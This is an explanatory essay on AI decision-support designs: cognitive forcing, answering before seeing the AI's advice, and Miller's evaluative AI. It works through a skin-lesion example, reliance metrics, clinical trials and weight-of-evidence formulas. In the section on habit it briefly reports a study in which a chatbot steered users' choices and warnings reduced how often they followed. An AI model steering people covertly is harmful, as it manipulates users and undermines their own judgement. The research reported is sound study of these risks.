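# Cognitive Forcing and Evaluative AI: Decision Support That Lets People Answer First

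## The designs and the problem they address

AI decision support is software that helps a person reach a judgement but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use it to read scans and lenders use it to assess loans. In most of these systems, a model analyses the case and shows its answer, often with an explanation, and the person accepts or rejects it. Researchers call this recommendation-driven support. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways people and models interact in such systems.

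Cognitive forcing and evaluative AI are two attempts to keep people from accepting a model's answer too quickly. A cognitive forcing function interrupts people at the moment of decision, for example by making them record their own answer before they see the model's. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the evaluative AI framework in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). It gives people evidence for and against the hypotheses they choose to examine, and it doesn't have to recommend anything.

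Both designs address people's failure to make good use of AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which people working with an AI typically did better than people working alone but worse than the AI by itself. This is partly because people follow wrong suggestions on cases they would have got right unaided. Explanations did little to help in the evidence Buçinca and colleagues review, and some studies suggest they made the problem worse, although designers had hoped that people who could see the AI's reasoning would notice its faults. Miller points to the opposite error, in which users distrust a system and largely ignore it, even when its advice is right.

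### One lesion, five designs

In an example from Miller, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's back through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. A well-known research version of this task offers seven possible diagnoses, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and basal cell carcinoma, a slower-growing cancer. The mark's position and colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding support basal cell carcinoma. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. To make the case harder, we can suppose that the model's top prediction is basal cell carcinoma and that the laboratory will later report melanoma.

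A tool that gives only a recommendation shows the doctor "basal cell carcinoma", perhaps with a probability. She can check it only against her own reading of the lesion and what she knows about the model's record. Such tools can still help. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a study in which 41 clinicians classified lesions more accurately with a model's probabilities than without them. With the probabilities, they were about as accurate as the model alone.

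A bare label can mislead because it may not be the diagnosis that the model rates most likely. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that reached specialist clinics after an AI assessment. The AI's diagnosis matched the laboratory-confirmed one in only 28.6% of cases. Poor images are one possible reason. Another is that the developers tuned the system to miss as few cancers as possible, so it may label a lesion "melanoma" even when the lesion has a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being melanoma. A doctor who sees only the label cannot tell whether the model gave melanoma a high probability or the system flagged it as a precaution.

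Adding an explanation leaves the recommendation unchanged and gives reasons for it, in this case the position, the scarring and the bleeding. The kind of reason depends on the technique. *SketchXplain* (2026), a method that explains image classifiers with sketches, uses four features of a lesion: asymmetry, an irregular border, variation in colour and a diameter above 6 mm. The doctor can then see whether the model's reasons match her own. According to Miller, she usually doesn't get the evidence against the recommendation, because the explanation exists to justify it. The explanation may therefore leave out the asymmetry and the change of colour, which ought to worry her.

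Researchers call the order used in the designs above AI-first. In the human-first order, the doctor enters a diagnosis before the screen shows anything from the model. Here she enters melanoma, then sees the same recommendation and explanation as before, and can keep her answer or change it. She may still follow the model's mistake, but the recommendation now contradicts a diagnosis she has already written down.

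Another design removes the recommendation and offers evidence for and against each diagnosis. Miller's mock-up lists the seven diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold, and the doctor picks which to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, she sees scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and asymmetry, itching and colour change as evidence against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working tool of this kind, called EvaSkan. The user uploads an image and selects a diagnosis, and EvaSkan gives each feature of the image a number showing how far it counts for or against that diagnosis. Its developers measured how accurately the underlying models classify lesions, but did not test whether doctors make better decisions with the tool.

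Presenting evidence can overlap with recommending an answer, since even bolding three entries in a list of seven gives a hint. The skin-cancer prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) lists evidence for and against each diagnosis and lets the doctor edit that evidence, but it also suggests the diagnoses.

Finally, the doctor can commit to a diagnosis and receive a critique of it. If she enters basal cell carcinoma, the critique lists the bleeding and scarring as consistent with that diagnosis and the asymmetry and recent colour change as inconsistent with it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) sets out instructions for a diagnostic chat assistant with a similar design. The assistant must ask whether the clinician would like to share an assessment before it starts its own analysis. A clinician who declines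 gets a ranked list of diagnoses with the evidence against each, and can submit near-final reasoning at the end for feedback. The design is a hybrid because the assistant also offers its own diagnoses. As the paper's title indicates, putting the clinician first carries a risk, because the clinician's answer becomes part of the input and can bias the output towards that answer, whether it is right or wrong.

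### When the output appears and what it contains

Two questions sort these designs. When does the AI's output reach the doctor, and what is in it?

| Design | When the output appears | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | At once | The model's diagnosis |
| Recommendation with explanation | At once | The model's diagnosis and the reasons for it |
| Recommendation after the doctor's own answer | After she records a diagnosis | The model's diagnosis, usually with reasons |
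| Evidence without a recommendation | When she selects a diagnosis to examine | Evidence for and against that diagnosis |
| Critique | After she commits to a diagnosis | Strengths and weaknesses of her diagnosis |

Cognitive forcing mainly changes when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on a task about replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could update their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. A comparison group saw the same suggestion and explanation immediately. Answering first is only one kind of forcing function, and the idea is older than its use with AI. In medicine, it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative explicitly. All these designs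 are meant to interrupt people so that they reason where they would otherwise go by habit.

One variant is harder to classify because it never shows the recommendation, only the explanation, and so changes the content of the support too. But the explanation still covers only the model's preferred answer. Miller therefore classes the forms of cognitive forcing built so far as recommendation-driven support with a pause added.

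Evaluative AI changes what the tool shows. It doesn't require the doctor to form a view before she looks at evidence, so she could open the tool with no opinion and click through all seven diagnoses. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested roughly this design in *Towards the New XAI*. Lay participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands. Nobody had to answer first, so the study tested the effect of what people see but not of when they see it.

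"Answer first, then critique" has to combine the two changes because a critique needs an answer to work on. If doctors do better with critiques than with ordinary recommendations, the gain might come from the critique or simply from having thought about the lesion beforehand. To tell which, an experiment needs another group that answers first and then gets an ordinary recommendation. Many studies, including the meal and house-price experiments, test only one part of the combination, so their results don't establish how well the two work together.

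Researchers also use the human-first order in experiments without intending it as a remedy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad. In 20 of them, participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise. Researchers like this procedure because it shows who changed their mind, but it also puts participants, including those in the comparison groups, through a mild forcing function. Their behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how doctors behave in a clinic where the recommendation is on the screen before they have looked at the patient.

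### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is disagreeing with it when it is right. As fractions:

over-reliance = (cases where the AI is wrong and the person agrees) ÷ (cases where the AI is wrong)

under-reliance = (cases where the AI is right and the person disagrees) ÷ (cases where the AI is right)

Suppose the doctor judges 20 lesions with a model that is wrong on 5. She agrees with it on 3 of those 5 and disagrees with it on 2 of the other 15. Her over-reliance is 3/5, or 60%, and her under-reliance is 2/15, or about 13%. Because the denominators differ, the percentages cannot be added or traded off directly. Her overall rate of agreement, 16 cases out of 20, is almost no help in judging whether she relied on the model wisely.

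These fractions measure agreement, not influence. The doctor may have reached the same wrong diagnosis as the model by herself. The problem is greatest when participants see no recommendation. In the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues compared participants' answers with a prediction that two of the three groups never saw, so "over-reliance" in those groups means matching a wrong prediction they hadn't seen. Some of these matches would occur without any AI, because a case that misleads a model may mislead people too. The printed formula also counts every case where participant and model are both wrong. With two options, they must then have given the same answer, but with three price bands they may have chosen different wrong ones.

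Other researchers try to isolate the AI's influence by using the person's first answer. Raees and Papangelis list a definition of over-reliance that counts only the correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones because of the AI, and divides by the number of cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Suppose the doctor had recorded a first answer for each of the 20 lesions, and it differed from the model's on 8. On one of those 8, she changed a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one. The other two times she agreed with a wrong answer, she had already made the same mistake on her own. Her over-reliance is now 1/8, or 12.5%, though the same final diagnoses gave 60% before. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies divide by the same thing.

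Both versions treat an answer as simply right or wrong. The Brier score also takes account of how sure the person was. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the person stated in case i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases. If the doctor puts an 80% probability on melanoma and the laboratory confirms it, the case contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the lesion proves harmless, it contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Confidence therefore improves the score when it is justified and worsens it sharply when it is not, so the score is useful for judging designs that aim to reduce unwarranted confidence.

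### Three outcomes that can move apart

A design can change how accurate people are across all cases, how accurate they are when the AI is wrong, and how well they later do the task without AI. These are separate outcomes, but it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

If the doctor in the 20-lesion example finds the right diagnosis whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, she is correct on 2 of the 5 lesions the model got wrong and 13 of the 15 it got right. That is 15 out of 20, or 75%, the same as the model alone. A design that makes her more sceptical might lead her to agree with only 1 of the 5 wrong answers, but also to reject 5 of the 15 right ones. Her accuracy when the model is wrong would double from 40% to 80%, but her accuracy over all cases would fall to 14 out of 20, or 70%.

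The general relation, under the same assumption, is

overall accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right. With a at 75%, one extra percentage point of under-reliance costs as much accuracy as three fewer points of over-reliance gain. With a model that is right 95% of the time the ratio is nineteen to one. And the assumption is generous: with seven diagnoses on offer, a doctor who rejects a wrong one still has six to choose from. Buçinca and colleagues stated separate hypotheses for the two kinds of accuracy, expecting an improvement when the AI is wrong and, as a consequence, an improvement overall. The consequence holds only if under-reliance stays low.

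Overall accuracy should not always be the deciding outcome, because it counts every error equally and a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI assistance raised the share of cancers that generalist doctors caught from 64.6% to 92.5%, while the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared fell by about 6 points. The underlying studies used curated images, so the size of this trade-off in ordinary practice is uncertain. Many doctors would still accept it, but they could not see it from a single accuracy figure.

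Later unaided skill is further removed from the other two. Researchers measure it by testing people after the AI has gone. A doctor who works out each diagnosis may do slightly worse at first than one who copies a good model's answers, but may improve while the other learns nothing that helps with later cases. Withholding the model's answer could also hurt learning if it deprives a novice of a correction she would have learned from. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), citing work by Bastani and colleagues, notes that unrestricted access to generative AI can harm learning and that guardrails largely mitigate the harm. An experiment that ends with the last assisted case cannot detect deskilling, the loss of ability through dependence on a tool. Raees and Papangelis find that reliance studies rarely measure it.

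## Why answering first should help, and why it might not

Cognitive forcing began as a remedy for mistakes that doctors make when working without AI. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, set out the idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that faulty thinking causes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to monitor their own reasoning and stop these errors before they do harm. His strategies ranged from universal ones to specific ones aimed at known pitfalls.

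Ten years later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) described forcing functions as a spectrum. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. Further along, a standing rule forbids a diagnosis until the doctor has ruled out others that she must not miss. At the weak end, a prompt encourages her to look for evidence against her first impression. The paper also described a habit very close to the human-first order. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and a doctor can ask colleagues to keep their diagnosis to themselves until she has formed her own.

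The evidence for these devices was uneven. Checklists had cut catheter infections in intensive care and deaths in surgery, but the catheter checklist worked by getting staff to carry out five known procedures, not to rethink a judgement. Croskerry and colleagues could cite no published examples for standing rules, ruling out the worst case or holding back a colleague's opinion.

### Trials among students and doctors

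Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, found that medical students trained in forcing strategies made no fewer errors than untrained students. They call their study the first experimental test of this training in medical students. Of 191 students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation, 145 received the training and 46 did not. All of them then diagnosed cases on a computer. Two cases had several correct diagnoses, to catch students who stop looking once they have found something. Two had an uncommon diagnosis, to catch students who settle for whatever comes easily to mind, and two more tested whether the training made students search too much. Evidence on this kind of teaching is also sparse. When BestBETs, which publishes short evidence reviews for emergency medicine, searched for studies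 of it, two of the 615 papers it found were relevant.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested something closer to a feature that interrupts a decision than training given weeks earlier. After each of ten cases, doctors had to fill in an on-screen checklist, called SLOW, before they could go on. It asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. Doctors using it averaged 2.8 correct answers, against 3.1 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, most of the 300 people recruited gave up early or gave unusable answers, leaving 76, fewer than half the number the researchers had calculated they needed. The tool also didn't measurably slow anyone down, and the researchers wondered whether people had just clicked through it.

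Guided reflection takes more work. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis, lists the findings for and against it, proposes alternatives, does the same for each of them and then ranks all the diagnoses. This is much like evaluative AI, except that the person supplies the evidence. In a 2016 review of attempts to improve diagnostic reasoning, Lambe and colleagues found it the most consistently successful method, with five studies supporting it. But in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four written cases. One group wrote down a first impression, while the others had to reflect and propose either two or six alternatives. The first-impression group got 47% of cases right and the reflecting groups got 42% and 41%, which is not a significant difference.

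The reflecting students did include the correct diagnosis somewhere in their lists in 70% and 72% of cases, although a list of several guesses is more likely to contain the right one by chance. They couldn't reliably pick it out, however. They changed their first diagnosis in 70 cases, from wrong to right in 30 and from right to wrong in 40. Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly and so have less to gain from reflection than experienced doctors. They also suggest that the study's cases may have been too simple, since earlier studies had found benefits mainly in complex ones.

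Two other results are more encouraging. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, reports that reflection made first- and second-year residents more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common reasoning errors made fewer of them when diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases. However, *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* reports three experiments in which teaching trainees to combine fast and slow reasoning did not change the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis.

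Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of the trial by Sherbino and colleagues, thinks the cause of the errors was misidentified. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), he and his co-authors conclude that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them to reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly argues that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. Gaps in knowledge limit what pausing can achieve, because it can only help doctors who already know enough to find their mistakes.

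These trials apply less directly to AI support than they might seem to, because a doctor who reconsiders her own first impression has no new information. A doctor who answers before seeing a model's output can then compare her judgement with the model's, and if they differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. Cognitive forcing could therefore work with AI support even if it fails when doctors only reconsider their own impressions. Three accounts of over-reliance give reasons to expect that it would.

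### Habit

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that works by pattern and habit (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind that works through reasons (System 2). People use the fast kind for most decisions because it takes little effort and is usually good enough. Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. People dislike the effort of checking every explanation, so they form a general opinion of how good the AI is and act on that. They then treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever the explanation contains. This would account for the finding that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. An interruption should break the habit and get people to read the explanation.

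The argument depends on slow thinking being better than the fast thinking it replaces, which isn't always true. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second. Miller also objects to treating slow thinking as the goal. A more demanding interruption isn't necessarily more effective, either. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) studied how different warnings, or none, affected 150 people when a chatbot was steering them. Participants followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without warnings and 53.7% with warnings that appeared at the moment of steering. When those warnings also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from either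 of the others.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Someone who takes time to think can still give an answer too close to the first one they saw. Suppose the screen shows "basal cell carcinoma" before the doctor has looked at the lesion. She looks for features that fit, finds the scarring and the bleeding, and gives less thought to the asymmetry than she would have if she had been considering melanoma. If the model gives a numerical estimate instead, she may adjust it in the right direction but stop too soon.

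If over-reliance arises because people anchor on the AI's recommendation, when they see it matters more than how much they deliberate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. A 30-second wait might have the same effect, but only for people who use the time to form a view. People who answer first are still anchored, but to their own answer, and whether that is an improvement depends on how good that answer is.

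### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the idea that over-reliance is a built-in weakness of human thought. They see it as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the task alone or check the answer with the help of the explanation, and she picks whichever offers the best return for the effort. They make the argument in words, but a simple version fits in one line. She checks rather than accepts when

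B × (p_check − p_accept) > c_check

where B is what a right answer is worth to her, the two p's are her chances of being right if she checks and if she accepts, and c_check is the effort of checking, in the same units as B. Checking must also be cheaper than solving the task alone, or she might as well do that. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking makes her certain. If a right answer earns one cent, checking gains her a fifth of a cent on average, and hardly anyone would bother. If it earns 50 cents, checking gains her ten.

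Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with a total of 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error.

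The first study used easy, medium and hard mazes, measuring 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. An easy maze takes about as long to solve as to check, whereas in a hard one the highlighted route saves a lot of searching.

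They then varied how much effort the explanation took to follow. Written directions ("left, up, right...") led to more over-reliance than highlighting and did no better than having no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Average over-reliance fell to zero in that group, which had only 15 people.

The fourth study kept the same mazes and explanations but changed the pay. Participants received one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they over-relied on the AI less when the pay was higher. In the fifth study, participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer was adjusted after each choice to find how much the explanation was worth to them. They gave up about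 17 more credits for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

The pay result is the best evidence that people are making a choice. The results for maze size and type of explanation could simply mean that more people notice an error when it is more visible, without weighing anything up. But that can't explain why the same person catches more errors for 50 cents than for one cent.

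It is less clear how far the account extends beyond mazes. A highlighted route is close to a proof, because users can see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. But a doctor can agree with every item on a list of features supporting basal cell carcinoma when the lesion is actually a melanoma. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many real explanations don't let users check whether the prediction is true, and that professionals with more at stake may weigh the effort of checking differently from people earning $4 for 20 minutes.

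One suggested explanation is that cognitive forcing works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. Someone who has already worked out an answer saves no effort by copying the model's. But if the software accepts any entry, the easiest thing to do is type a guess and wait for the recommendation, in which case the forcing function adds only one click.

### Defending the first answer

People who have written down an answer may want to keep it. O'Sullivan and Schofield interviewed 20 doctors and students as they worked through their cases and noticed that they rarely changed their minds after answering, though they did so slightly more often with the SLOW tool. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their initial idea.

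Psychologists have studied the same situation with human advisers. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who made a tentative choice before hearing advice with people who heard the advice first. A common measure in this research is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

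If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 46, the weight given to the advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means she split the difference and 1 means she adopted it. The measure requires numerical answers and a first estimate, so it can't be calculated for someone who saw the advice before forming a view. For a diagnosis, the nearest equivalent is how often people switch when they disagree with the adviser.

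Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give their own estimates more weight than an adviser's, which they called egocentric discounting. Their explanation was that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If this explanation is right, showing people a model's reasons should make them more willing to revise their answers toward the model's.

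Whether 0.3 is too low depends on who is more accurate. If the true value is 60, the person in the example has cut her error from 20 to 14 when she could have cut it to zero. If it is 40, she has picked up an error of 6 and avoided one of 20. Over many cases, suppose both parties are right on average and their errors are independent. The weight that minimises the mean squared error is then

best weight on advice = (own error variance) ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

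Two equally good judges should give their estimates equal weight. If the person's typical error is twice the model's, her error variance is four times as large, and the best weight on the model's estimate is 0.8. Take the model's mean squared error as 1, so that hers is 4. With a weight of 0.8, her combined estimate has an error of 0.8, better than either alone. With a weight of 0.3, the error is 0.49 × 4 + 0.09 × 1, or about 2.05, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the model by itself. Too little reliance can therefore produce this result, which researchers often blame on over-reliance.

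### Telling the explanations apart

| Account | When answering first should help most | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | When the person knows enough to spot the error once she looks | Other interruptions, such as a delay, should help too |
| Anchoring | When she forms a real view before seeing the AI's answer | Answering first should beat a delay of equal length in which she forms no view |
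| Effort | When she would otherwise find checking not worth the trouble | Cheaper checking or higher stakes should also reduce over-reliance, and a token first answer should do nothing |
| Defending the first answer | When her first answer is right and the AI is wrong | Under-reliance should rise, and she should keep wrong first answers as well as right ones |

All four accounts allow over-reliance to fall, so measuring it alone can't settle which is right. Experiments also need to report under-reliance, and preferably how often people abandoned a wrong first answer. Differences between people also give some evidence. If the habit account is right, people high in Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, should check more readily without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to matter less to such people, but found no sign of this on their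 hard mazes and only a hint of it in an exploratory analysis of the medium ones.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, has a more basic doubt about how much we learn when a forcing function works. In a post on a statistics blog, she admits to some disappointment when the answer to a serious problem turns out to be "interrupt people". The result suggests that people weren't paying attention, but gives little idea of how to help those who think carefully from mistaken beliefs, which she expects to be the harder problem. She grants that interrupting people may have a large effect compared with the alternatives, and that it is better to say openly that the interruption helped than to credit a clever new explanation or chart.

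A comment under the post, evidently also hers, proposes treating the effect of forcing as an estimate of how much attention alone can achieve, and so as a baseline that more elaborate support would have to beat. A screen of evidence for and against each diagnosis also slows the doctor down, so testing it, like testing a critique, requires a comparison group of doctors who think first and then see an ordinary recommendation.

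## How evaluative AI works

Miller makes his case for evaluative AI with two imaginary friends, both of whom have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are proposing and tells you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you propose, but never gives you an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

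In Miller's view, most decision support resembles Bluster, and people can't choose which options the tool comments on. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma and finds the reasons weak can ask the tool for little else. Some tools offer contrastive explanations, which answer questions such as "why basal cell carcinoma and not melanoma?", but the answers give only reasons against melanoma and no evidence for it.

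### Why the person should choose the hypothesis

Miller starts from an account of how people reach a diagnosis, a process the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abductive reasoning. A person notices something surprising, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and tentatively accepts the one that fits best. New evidence can start the process again.

A doctor using an ordinary AI tool has to explain both the lesion and the model's answer, which means guessing how the model reached it. Evaluative AI should let her concentrate on the lesion, because its evidence bears directly on the possible diseases. She still has to judge whether that evidence is sound, so she has less work to do in assessing the tool, but still some.

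Miller also builds on the Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed from studies of expert decision makers. A frame is a person's working model of what is going on, and a hypothesis is one kind of frame. The data are the person's observations and what they infer from them. The frame and the data shape each other. For example, a doctor who suspects melanoma will ask whether the mark has changed recently, and the answer may strengthen her suspicion or make her think of something else. According to Klein and colleagues, people use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely ones and then examine these one at a time. Good decision makers look for evidence against each possibility as well as for it.

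Evaluative AI should fit into this process, with the person supplying the frame and the tool supplying data. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* argues that Miller's framework leaves unclear how the tool should adapt as a person's reasoning changes. The paper proposes a tool that scores each hypothesis against the evidence and updates its support as the user adds or excludes hypotheses.

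Miller doesn't want tools to suppress intuition, because it produces the first hypotheses. He cites a gastroenterology study in which doctors diagnosed clearly better by intuition than by reasoning methodically from hypotheses to tests. He also cites an argument that many famous biases arise partly because experiments have people read a description and answer once. The biases are less common when people can practise, gather information and get feedback. He notes that the people who ignored explanations in AI experiments were mostly members of the public with little at stake, and that experts may behave differently. But experts might also ignore lists of evidence, so his own proposal is uncertain too.

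This is also why he thinks the existing forcing designs don't go far enough. A doctor who has to write down "melanoma" first has thought of an option for herself, which Miller counts as progress. But if the model recommends basal cell carcinoma, she still can't ask the tool about the strengths of her own diagnosis. The tool is still what Miller calls Bluster, except that it gives its recommendation later. He wants the person to decide which hypotheses to examine and when, and the machine to respond to those choices.

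### Testing an early diagnosis

Miller cites a doctoral thesis by Jenny Rudolph to support his emphasis on contrary evidence. By his account, the anaesthesiology residents in her study who made the best decisions jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

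Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied how doctors get stuck on a wrong diagnosis during a crisis. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, describe the exercise in detail. Thirty-nine residents each took over the anaesthetic in a simulation that lasted about 25 minutes. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating room, representing a 29-year-old woman who needed her appendix out urgently. The resident could not get enough air into her lungs. Several diagnoses seemed plausible, but the evidence contradicted all except one, a plug of mucus that partly blocked the breathing tube.

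Rudolph sorted the residents' behaviour into four patterns. Some stalled because they couldn't form a diagnosis to act on. Others fixated on an early diagnosis and mostly repeated a single treatment for it. A third group, which she called diagnostic vagabonds, thought of many diagnoses but tested none of them thoroughly. The fourth group, the adaptive residents, worked through the standard tests and treatments for a diagnosis step by step, ruled it out if these failed, and moved on to another.

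This account complicates Miller's summary because the fixated residents had also formed an early diagnosis, so having one can't explain why the adaptive residents did better. The adaptive residents succeeded because they tested theirs properly. Rudolph attributes the failures to weak reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge, a very different view from Norman's.

Morrison and colleagues turned the four patterns into a mathematical model of a doctor who updates her diagnosis as she acts. It includes a simple rule for how much attention she pays to new findings:

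weight on new findings = (1 − plausibility of the current diagnosis)ᵏ

Plausibility runs from 0 to 1, and k allows for differences between people and situations. With k at 1, a doctor who finds her diagnosis 50% plausible gives new findings a weight of 0.5. At 90% the weight falls to 0.1, and the rest of her updated judgement assumes that she is right, so her existing confidence makes her more confident. In the model, this makes her fixate on a wrong diagnosis, but it also helps her settle on a correct one. A later paper from the same project, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, concludes that confirmation bias, usually regarded as a defect, can be useful.

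If this rule is roughly right, showing the doctor contrary evidence will help most while she still has doubts. Evaluative AI may also encourage vagabonding, because she can click through all seven diagnoses without thinking hard about any of them. A tool could instead focus on the evidence against her preferred answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares such a design with a balanced list in Miller's style.

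### From seven diagnoses to a list of evidence

Miller's skin-lesion interface starts with a dermatoscope image and background information, such as where on the body the lesion is. The tool uses these to choose three of the seven diagnoses to put in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). Miller admits that a real tool would be unlikely to pick these three together, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two.

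When the doctor picks one of the three diagnoses, the tool lists the evidence for and against it, and might also show similar past cases. She can then look at another diagnosis or stop, and she makes the final decision using whatever else she knows about the patient. Miller would like tools to record the decision, the alternatives the doctor rejected, and the evidence behind the decision, including evidence that only the doctor had.

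The mock-up leaves open how a tool should work out that bleeding supports one diagnosis and counts against another. Miller mentions several techniques. The one that Le and colleagues used in both their house-price experiment and their skin-cancer tool is the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted this idea, which also goes back to Peirce, to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. For a hypothesis h and a feature x,

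weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

where P(x | h) is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the feature makes no difference.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. In terms of odds, the rule is

P(h | x) ÷ P(not h | x) = [P(h) ÷ P(not h)] × [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

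so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after seeing x = log odds before + weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that is twice as likely in patients with flu as in patients without it. The fever doubles the odds of flu, but whether flu is then likely depends on how common it was to begin with.

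To combine several weights, we add them. Suppose the three bold diagnoses are equally likely at first, so basal cell carcinoma has a probability of 0.33, or odds of 1:2. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 20% of the other lesions do. The ratio is 3, so bleeding has a weight of +1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and raises the odds to 3:2. If 30% of basal cell carcinomas and 60% of the others have recently changed colour, the ratio is 0.5, so a colour change has a weight of −0.69 and lowers the odds to 3:4, a probability of 0.43. The two weights add up to +0.41.

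A doctor could easily misread that total. It means the evidence has made basal cell carcinoma more likely than it was, but the lesion is still probably something else. If all seven diagnoses had started out equally likely, the same evidence would have raised the probability only from 0.14 to 0.20.

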